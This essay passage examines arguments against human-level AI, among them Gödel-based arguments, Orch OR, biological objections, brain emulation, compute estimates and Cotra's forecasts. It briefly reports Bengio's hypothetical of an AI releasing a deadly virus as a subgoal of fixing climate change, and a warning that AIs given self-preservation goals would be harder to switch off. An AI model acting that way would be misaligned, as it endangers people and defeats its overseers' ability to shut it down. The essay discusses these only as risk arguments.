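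Even a flawless version of the Lucas-Penrose argument would show little about how capable a machine could be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes the argument as refuting the idea that people could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. That is correct only if "same" means "exactly the same". Lucas granted that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question it could not answer "niggling". He also thought someone might one day create a mind from a very complicated system of valves and relays, though he would then have refused to call it a machine. That concession doesn't extend to an ordinary digital computer, which follows its program however complicated it becomes.

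Computers can work through Gödel's reasoning. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to verify a proof of the incompleteness theorem. The limit Lucas predicted concerns only the sentence that a machine can't prove about itself. No mathematician has identified the corresponding sentence about their own brain, let alone seen that it was true.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

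Penrose still needed an uncomputable process and a place for it in the brain. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that are made of the protein tubulin and help cells keep their shape. In quantum mechanics an object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, and Penrose and Hameroff suggested that tubulin molecules enter superpositions of two shapes. Because the shapes distribute mass differently, each corresponds to a slightly different curvature of spacetime. Penrose thinks that such a difference can't last long and that the superposition therefore collapses by itself. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction or "Orch OR", these collapses produce moments of consciousness and supply the uncomputable process.

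The time to collapse is t = ħ/E, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy involved in separating the two versions of the mass. More tubulin means a larger E and a quicker collapse. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), the theory at first used a t of 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. That required about 20 billion tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose began to use a ten-millionth of a second, which needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of those in the brain.

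The superposition has to survive until gravity collapses it, which is difficult in a warm, wet brain. When an ion or a water molecule bumps into an object, the particle's path afterwards depends on where the object was. The particle therefore carries away information about the object's position, which destroys the superposition in a process called decoherence.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a quantum superposition could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides at once, some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with any of the ions ruins the superposition. One ion alone would collide after about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, but with a million ions the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about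 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark calculated that a kink of electric charge travelling along the tube could be in two places at once for 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed with Tegmark about neurons but said that their theory, Orch OR, never needed a neuron to fire and not fire at once. They objected that his analysis of microtubules dealt with travelling kinks, which Orch OR does not have. In Orch OR, the two versions of a tubulin molecule differ by shifts about the size of an atomic nucleus, whereas Tegmark had used the width of a microtubule. The decoherence time in his formula is inversely proportional to this distance, so the change alone makes that time about ten million times longer. After further corrections for electric charge and the surrounding material, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴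 seconds.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a neuron, Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Decoherence of a microtubule, Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence of a microtubule, Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with shielding by ordered water and actin | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Collapse in the original Orch OR theory | 0.025 |
| Collapse in the 2014 version | 10⁻⁷ |
| Brain activity relevant to thought | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

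The corrected figure is still at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suggested that energy from metabolism keeps the water around microtubules orderly, and that a gel of the protein actin protects them further. The 2014 version avoids the problem by having collapses happen much sooner, at a rate of ten million per second. Hameroff and Penrose then have to connect these collapses with perceptions and brain rhythms that are about 100,000 times slower. According to Ma and Wang, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that vibrations of slightly different frequencies interfere to produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

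Hagan and colleagues also objected that, by Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replied that this criticism is mistaken about the range of temperatures concerned. The disagreement over distance affects the result far more. The correct distance depends on what the theory puts into superposition. The theory's proponents are entitled to specify this, but they still have to show that any such superposition occurs.

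Ma and Wang describe later experiments that found unusual optical effects in microtubules. In one, energy from light spread about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, farther than the simplest non-quantum account easily explains, and anaesthetics shortened the distance. In another, large numbers of light-absorbing units in microtubules emitted ultraviolet light cooperatively, an effect called superradiance. Most of this evidence comes from microtubules outside any living brain. The energy also spread less than the length of a single tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres, while Orch OR needs a quantum state shared across billions of these units.

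Simulations in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) add to the doubt. The superradiant state extended across the whole of a perfectly regular microtubule, but it broke up into local patches when the positions or energies of the units were irregular.

Supporters put more weight on anaesthesia. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024) found that rats given a microtubule-stabilising drug took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, interprets such results as evidence for a collective quantum state. The results do suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules. But neurons also use microtubules for ordinary purposes such as transport, so a drug could affect consciousness through them by conventional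 chemistry.

A more telling test would be whether anaesthetics, at the doses doctors use, reversibly weaken the cooperative light emission. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes this test as part of a case for measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) consider quantum effects well supported in some enzymes, where hydrogen nuclei tunnel through energy barriers, but regard quantum computation in microtubules on the scale of thought as speculative.

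Physicists have also looked for gravitational collapse. In some versions of the theory, collapsing matter should emit faint radiation, and in 2021 a team using a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding none beyond the background. In October 2026, physicists were still discussing what that result excludes. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) returned to the question that month in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* Lajos Diósi, who devised a similar collapse theory before Penrose, is a co-author.

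Better evidence for quantum effects in the brain still wouldn't show that brains do anything uncomputable. An ordinary computer can calculate whatever a standard quantum computer can, though it may need vastly more time. A brain that relied on quantum computing might therefore be impractical to simulate. That would hinder whole brain emulation but have little bearing on AI designed in another way. Penrose's position requires collapse to follow an uncomputable law, which goes beyond quantum mechanics as physicists know it, and none of these experiments tested that. He believed in such a law because of the argument from Gödel, and Chalmers observes that without that argument there is little reason to believe in uncomputable physics.

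### Organisms and uses that nobody listed

Biologists who deny that organisms are machines have a different objection to computability. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that living things find uses for objects that no fixed list could contain. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver, which can also open a paint tin, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Its uses depend on what someone wants and what else is at hand, so nobody could work them all out from its properties. The three concluded that AI based on algorithms will not reach general intelligence because, in their view, a program can search only the possibilities its design allows.

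Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extended this to cognition in general. Before solving a problem, an organism has to pick out which of the countless features of its surroundings matter. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it can do this because it sets its own goals, which ultimately come from its need to stay alive. Its goals, actions and the opportunities it notices keep changing one another, and they argue that no algorithm can completely capture that process.

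If this is correct, it contradicts the premise that whatever the brain does for intelligence is computable. But the lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that the brain does anything uncomputable. A program that simulated a brain's physics would contain no list of uses, only equations for cells and molecules. If those equations were accurate, the simulated person would think of the fishing spear whenever the real one would. Jaeger and his colleagues therefore have to deny that any such equations could determine what an organism does, even to within the organism's own noise. This is a much stronger claim about physics than the observation that screwdrivers have countless uses.

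A computer also doesn't need to find every use for a screwdriver to match people, because no person has found them all. Psychologists measure this ability by asking people for unusual uses of everyday objects. In *Best Humans Still Outperform Artificial Intelligence in a Creative Divergent Thinking Task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat them.

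Jaeger could fairly object that chatbots learned from a great deal of human writing about ropes and boxes, and that proposing a use is easier than noticing one in the middle of a task. Still, the result counts against the idea that a program can offer only what its designers foresaw, because the answers came from training and nobody at the companies that built these chatbots wrote down uses for a candle.

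The claim about goals is more relevant to rogue AI. Bengio's argument doesn't require an AI to want things for itself as an animal does, which a system without a body to maintain may never do. He defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it uses a deadly virus as a means to that goal, which it could do without caring whether it survives.

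### Complex systems and mathematical models

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a mathematical argument that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer.

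Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the climate or an economy, where many different parts interact, the interactions change, and the system never settles down. Physicists can predict a planet's orbit because a few unchanging laws govern it, but no comparable equations exist for a brain. They also reject the suggestion that a computer could learn the model from data. Machine learning works when the examples are representative of what comes later, but a complex system keeps moving into conditions it has never been in.

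Much of this is plausible as a claim about prediction, but matching a system's abilities doesn't require predicting its behavior. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular street in a month's time, yet a computer model of the atmosphere keeps producing realistic fronts and storms for as long as it runs. Likewise, a program could be as intelligent as a certain person and still fail to predict that person's next sentence, which the person's friends can't predict either.

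A more basic gap in the argument is that AI developers don't need a model of the brain. Evolution produced intelligence without modelling anything, and in 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without imitating how he thought. A supplement to a book on AI risk, *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, uses Deep Blue to argue that what matters is whether machines can "predict and steer the world". Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no other kind of system can have the brain's capabilities, and the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't show that.

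Their point about data is harder to dismiss, because LLMs do learn from past examples and may well fail when conditions change. But people also learn from the past and do badly in circumstances unlike any they have known. To support the word "never", Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that people can cope with new conditions in a way that a trained system can't acquire. If that way is a complex process in the brain, the question is again whether something else could do the same job.

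Landgrebe and Smith's argument, unlike the one from Gödel, includes predictions about everyday abilities, and later evidence counts against one of them. They devoted a chapter to why machines will not master human language, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the first edition came out. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character.

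Five minutes of small talk does not show mastery of language, and Landgrebe and Smith's prediction could still be true if mastery means handling any conversation as well as any person could. But short conversations can also go anywhere, so the theoretical obstacle should already have mattered in them. If such an obstacle exists, machines can get further before reaching it than Landgrebe and Smith's account of language suggested, and the two have no theorem establishing where it is.

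### Understanding and consciousness

In his review of Penrose, Chalmers separates three questions that people often treat as one: what it would take to simulate the brain's physical activity, to produce conscious awareness, and to explain awareness. Someone could hold that a computer can simulate everything the brain does but that the simulation would feel nothing. Only the question about simulation bears on what a machine could do.

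Searle introduced the Chinese room in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He thought that brains are machines and that only a machine could think, but he denied that running a program is enough for understanding. This is an objection to Bengio's premise that an ability depends on the computation and not on the tissue.

Critics answered that although the person in the room doesn't know Chinese, the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle told them to imagine that the person memorises the rules and works outdoors. The person would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any of the words mean. Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain, which amounts to whole brain emulation. In reply, Searle imagined water pipes in place of the neurons. The person opens and closes valves according to the rules, the water flows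 just as the impulses would, and the right answers come out. He thought it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes understand Chinese.

Many philosophers don't find that obvious. The pipes would have to match a brain with hundreds of trillions of synapses, and intuitions about plumbing on that scale may be worthless. But the dispute isn't about how well the room performs. Searle's example works only if the room's answers are good, since nobody would be tempted to think that a room producing nonsense understood anything.

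The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). He uses "biological naturalism", originally Searle's term, for the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and Seth connects experience with how they continually predict and regulate the body's condition. Cells constantly maintain and rebuild themselves, and a brain has no clear division between the program and the material that runs it. He concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, though the prospect becomes more realistic as systems become more like brains or living things.

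Seth makes no comparable claim about intelligence. He warns against assuming that intelligence (roughly, doing the right thing) and consciousness (having experiences) come together just because they do in humans. On his view, an AI could design new drugs, run a company or win a war without being conscious.

His view would affect performance only if some task required consciousness. Penrose believed that mathematical insight does, so he could object to both machine consciousness and machine ability. Wiest, too, thinks the quantum theory has the advantage of giving consciousness a causal role. Consciousness may have that role in people, but it doesn't follow that a system without it must fail at what people do consciously. Drivers concentrate consciously at a difficult junction, for example, but driverless cars get through junctions too. Someone who thinks otherwise should be able to name a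 task and explain why no unconscious process could do it. Penrose did both, but his explanation requires people to be more certain about human reasoning than they are.

In May 2023 Bengio described both intelligence and consciousness as matters of computation, which opened him to these objections. He was more guarded three months later in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a 19-author report that he co-wrote and Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted computational functionalism about consciousness as a working hypothesis, acknowledging that philosophers dispute it. On that assumption, they checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system. They judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness,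 but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

By 2025 Bengio presented functionalism about consciousness as one side of an open debate. In "Illusions of AI consciousness", a short article in *Science*, he and Eric Elmoznino described researchers who consider consciousness inherently biological and others who think it depends only on how a system processes information, without trying to decide between the two views. They focused on what could happen if people come to believe that AI systems are conscious, whether or not this is true. People might then give the systems legal rights or a goal of self-preservation, and find it harder to switch them off.

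## From possible in principle to buildable in practice

Even if the objections from Gödel, quantum physics and biology all fail, and some program would match people at most cognitive tasks, people might never find that program or might be unable to afford it.

A program can be easy to describe but too large to build. For example, a computer could chat as well as a person by looking up replies in a table that lists every possible conversation with a sensible human reply to each. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of only 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short program can also be hard to find. A 1,000-bit program would fit in a text message, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length, so nobody could find a good one by trying them all.

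People could close this gap in three obvious ways: by copying a brain, by building computers as powerful as a brain and hoping to find software that makes good use of them, or by working out the principles by which brains learn. Bengio's argument depends on working out the principles, though forecasters have paid more attention to computing power.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers's emulation argument assumes that people will be able to copy a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, described what this would require. Researchers would have to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of how each part behaves, and run the model with a real or simulated body.

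They would also have to know how much detail to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects, and the choice of level affects how much computing the model needs. The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain modelled as a network of simple spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A model that also followed electrical signals through the branches of each cell would need 10²², and one that included the cell's metabolism would need 10²⁵.

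Seventeen years later, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still listed the necessary level of detail as an open question, which they think only experiments can settle. An emulation might need to include hormones, the diffusion of signalling molecules, or glia (the brain cells that aren't neurons).

Emulation needs two kinds of data. Researchers record neurons in a living animal to learn how they behave, then kill the animal to map how they connect. For the map, they harden the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A human brain about 15 centimetres long would yield nearly four million slices at 40 nanometres each. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The pictures show the shape of the cells but very little about their molecules,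 which affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires.

Mapping has progressed faster than recording. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons in 2008 and can now record several thousand at once. Microscopes that detect calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to separate individual pulses. Nobody has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, not even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

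The worm shows the limits of a wiring diagram. Biologists published one for it in 1986, and models based on that diagram now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal. A diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what they do to each other. Recordings of an undisturbed animal often don't settle this either, because a model can produce the same activity with many different settings, so researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

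The largest success so far has been with the fruit fly. In October 2024 an international team called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues used an earlier version of this map for the simulation mentioned above (*Nature*, 2024). Their model had more than 125,000 neurons, all following the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. The number of synapses between two neurons determined how strongly one affected the other, and each neuron's predicted chemical messenger determined whether it excited or inhibited its targets.

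The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons to predict which others would fire. Roughly nine in ten of these and similar predictions matched experiments on real flies, including some in which light activated chosen neurons. That is impressive for a model in which every neuron is identical. But most of the predictions were about whether particular neurons take part in feeding or grooming, not how a fly behaves over several hours. The model doesn't learn or include hunger, and it is inactive until someone stimulates it.

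A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost around $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 for the worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and that is optimistic because human neurons are larger and more tangled. The cost would have to fall to about a cent per neuron to map a whole human brain for $1 billion.

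The largest complete wiring diagram has grown from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a human wiring diagram would take another nineteen doublings and be finished in about 2107. A trend based on two points is weak evidence, and better automatic tracing could speed up the work considerably. Still, 2107 is not far from 2125, the year by which the median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave a human emulation a 50% chance.

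Computing power may be less of an obstacle than data. Researchers have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train LLMs. But nobody has a human wiring diagram, so these networks don't copy the brain's connections. The field is also tiny, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money would help, but emulation gives little reason to expect human-level AI within 20 years.

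It also aims at more than Bengio's argument requires. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. For example, they say an LLM trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. This would be a serious flaw in a copy of a person, but it matters much less in a system that only has to be as capable as people in general.

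### Matching the brain's computing power

Developers who don't want to copy a brain can still ask whether their computers are as powerful as one. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so he asked how many of these operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the brain's tasks equally well with the right software.

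His main method is to count what the parts do. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average a pulse reaches each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each pulse, then:

low estimate = 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 pulses per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high estimate = 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 pulse per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

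Most of the uncertainty is about how much computation happens at synapses and inside neurons. A sceptic who thinks a neuron's branches do elaborate calculations of their own would give a higher figure.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job engineers can imitate, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and motion with about a billion instructions per second. The brain is some 75,000 times heavier than the retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina.

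Physics also sets a loose upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith treated this as a rough ceiling, because a floating-point operation on an ordinary computer erases many bits. He also considered comparing how quickly brains and computers move information, but got no firm figure from it.

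Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. A single Nvidia H100, a GPU that companies bought by the hundred thousand to train LLMs, already performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that neural networks use. But an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly found that simulations of mammal brains run short of memory and of bandwidth between chips before they run short of computing speed.

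A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30, since thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3, released in 2025.

| Assumed rate of the brain (FLOP/s) | Brain's total over 30 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training compared with the brain's total | Grok-3's training compared with the brain's total |
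|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 2,100 times | 49,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | 21 times | 490 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 times | 4.9 times |
| 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.00002 times | 0.0005 times |

So unless Carlsmith's range is far too low, training Grok-3 took more computation than any human brain performs in a lifetime. Yet neither Grok-3 nor GPT-4 was better than people at everything. GPT-4 could explain tax law but could also miscount the letters in a word.

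A computer's ability depends on its software as well as its computing power. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that as algorithms improved, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. Two networks trained a few years apart with the same number of FLOP can therefore differ greatly in ability.

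The 30-year total also leaves out everything that happened before birth. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while an LLM starts from random weights. A child also hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13 or so, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, 150,000 times as many. So brains either learn from language much more efficiently than LLMs do or bring a lot of prior knowledge to it, and probably both.

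### A forecast from biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to use such comparisons to forecast when "transformative AI" (TAI) would arrive in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The term means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

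The anchors are her guesses about the first of these quantities. The lowest starts from the computing a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest starts from the computing done by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to three anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and extrapolate how much training it would need. These three differ in how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. If feedback takes months instead of seconds, each lesson takes millions of times more computing. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many settings training would have to find. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

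Combining these with her assumptions about prices and spending, she put the median date at around 2050. The median is less informative than the spread. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so almost any date this century fits one of them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The necessary computing depends on which algorithms people have discovered, he said, and nobody can determine that by studying a brain. He pointed to Moravec, who in 1988 had used similar reasoning to predict that supercomputers would match people by 2010. Computers did reach roughly the power Moravec thought necessary, but this did not produce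 human-level AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

Karnofsky's defence is reasonable, but it greatly limits what the anchors can show. If they only show that human-level AI is unlikely to need more than a certain amount of computing, we can't use them to judge whether to expect it in 2030 or 2060, and Bengio's argument depends on that difference.

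Nobody can fully check a forecast whose median lies decades ahead, but later evidence counts against one of Cotra's inputs. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. Halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues measured, would cut it about 500-fold. They measured only text prediction, and only up to 2023, so the true difference for transformative AI could be smaller, but the error pushes her date later than it should be. In 2022, within two years of making the forecast, Cotra moved her median a decade earlier, to 2040. She now thought that a less capable system could be transformative if it sped up AI research, and that training on tasks with quick feedback was more likely to be enough.

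### Finding the principles of learning

On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), Bengio described where his hunch about simple principles came from. When he began graduate study in 1985, most AI researchers thought of intelligence as a "huge bag of tricks", a mass of knowledge plus ways of searching and combining it. They typed in rules by hand and always had more to add. If a machine could instead learn all that knowledge, its builders would only have to specify the learning method, which might take just a few equations.

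Bengio's hypothesis is more plausible than it first sounds, because it allows what an intelligent system knows to be complex as long as the procedure for learning it is simple. GPT-4 contains an enormous number of weights that nobody can summarise, but the procedure that set them is short enough for a textbook. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to discover something on the scale of a theory in physics, whereas if it is wrong, they may have to discover thousands of separate mechanisms, and nobody can predict how long that would take.

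The genome is one piece of evidence that the instructions for building a brain are compact compared with the result. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to under 800 megabytes. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of where each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take around 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify the brain's wiring connection by connection, and the wiring has to come from general rules of growth and from learning. But 800 megabytes is still enough to encode a great many specialized innate abilities. Some clearly did evolve, since foals walk within hours of birth and spiders build webs without being taught.

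AI research supplies better evidence because it has tested particular principles. One of them, which Bengio credits to Hinton, is distributed representation. In older AI, a symbol such as "cat" got its meaning only from its listed relations to other symbols. A neural network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the lists for "cat" and "dog" are similar because the words appear in similar contexts. A network that has learned something about cats can then apply it to a new sentence about dogs. Bengio used this idea in a language model in 2000.

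Another principle is attention. In 2014 Bengio and his colleagues were working on machine translation, and existing networks had to take in an entire French text before producing any English. He contrasted this with a person translating, who keeps a finger on the current place in the French and moves it along. His group let the network choose which part of the input to concentrate on at each step. Within about two years Google had built the method into Google Translate, and in 2017 researchers at Google stacked many layers of attention to make the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs. Engineers soon found that transformers also worked well on images, which suggests that not every ability needs its own mechanism, since attention had been devised for translation.

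As developers increase a network's size and the amount of data, it predicts the next word more accurately, and these scaling curves are regular enough to forecast. Bengio suspects that a theory could explain this regularity, but he told ACM ByteCast that none existed yet. He also said that nobody understands why better prediction led to a command of language.

The curves show that a simple recipe keeps improving, but they don't prove the hypothesis, because the improvement could stop short of human-level AI. They still complicate Bengio's argument, since Claim 3 ties the danger to knowing the principles behind superintelligence. If progress comes mostly from scale, developers may be able to follow the recipe and build a potentially rogue AI while understanding very little about why it works, much as people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

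In a 2026 interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, CBS News asked Bengio whether the field had achieved his early goal of finding simple principles that explain intelligence and allow people to build it. He answered, "Beyond our expectations." That is a fair description of progress in building intelligent machines, but the claim that the field has also explained intelligence is harder to reconcile with his remark two years earlier that nobody understands the main effect of scale.

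### Can a machine learn human behaviour at all?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues claim to have proved that this approach is hopeless (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept the brain-as-machine premise that human thinking is a form of computation. They dispute the step from that premise to a machine that people can actually build, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

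Their argument uses complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run the second method, and far longer than the age of the universe if *n* were 200.

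Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can have as many as she likes, free of errors, and can use any machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies:

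Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *n* measures how complex situations can be, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that chance is 0.4%, and *A* only has to beat it by a margin ε that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that also doesn't shrink too fast. The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable even with requirements this weak.

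The proof shows that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that mathematicians already consider intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a single bit as its label. Either a short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. This is hard because a perfect rule can be so well hidden that its output looks like noise, as in a good cipher. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved the problem intractable, given standard assumptions.

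The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the stream from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect rule exists. If none does, there is no such rule.
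5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it carefully.

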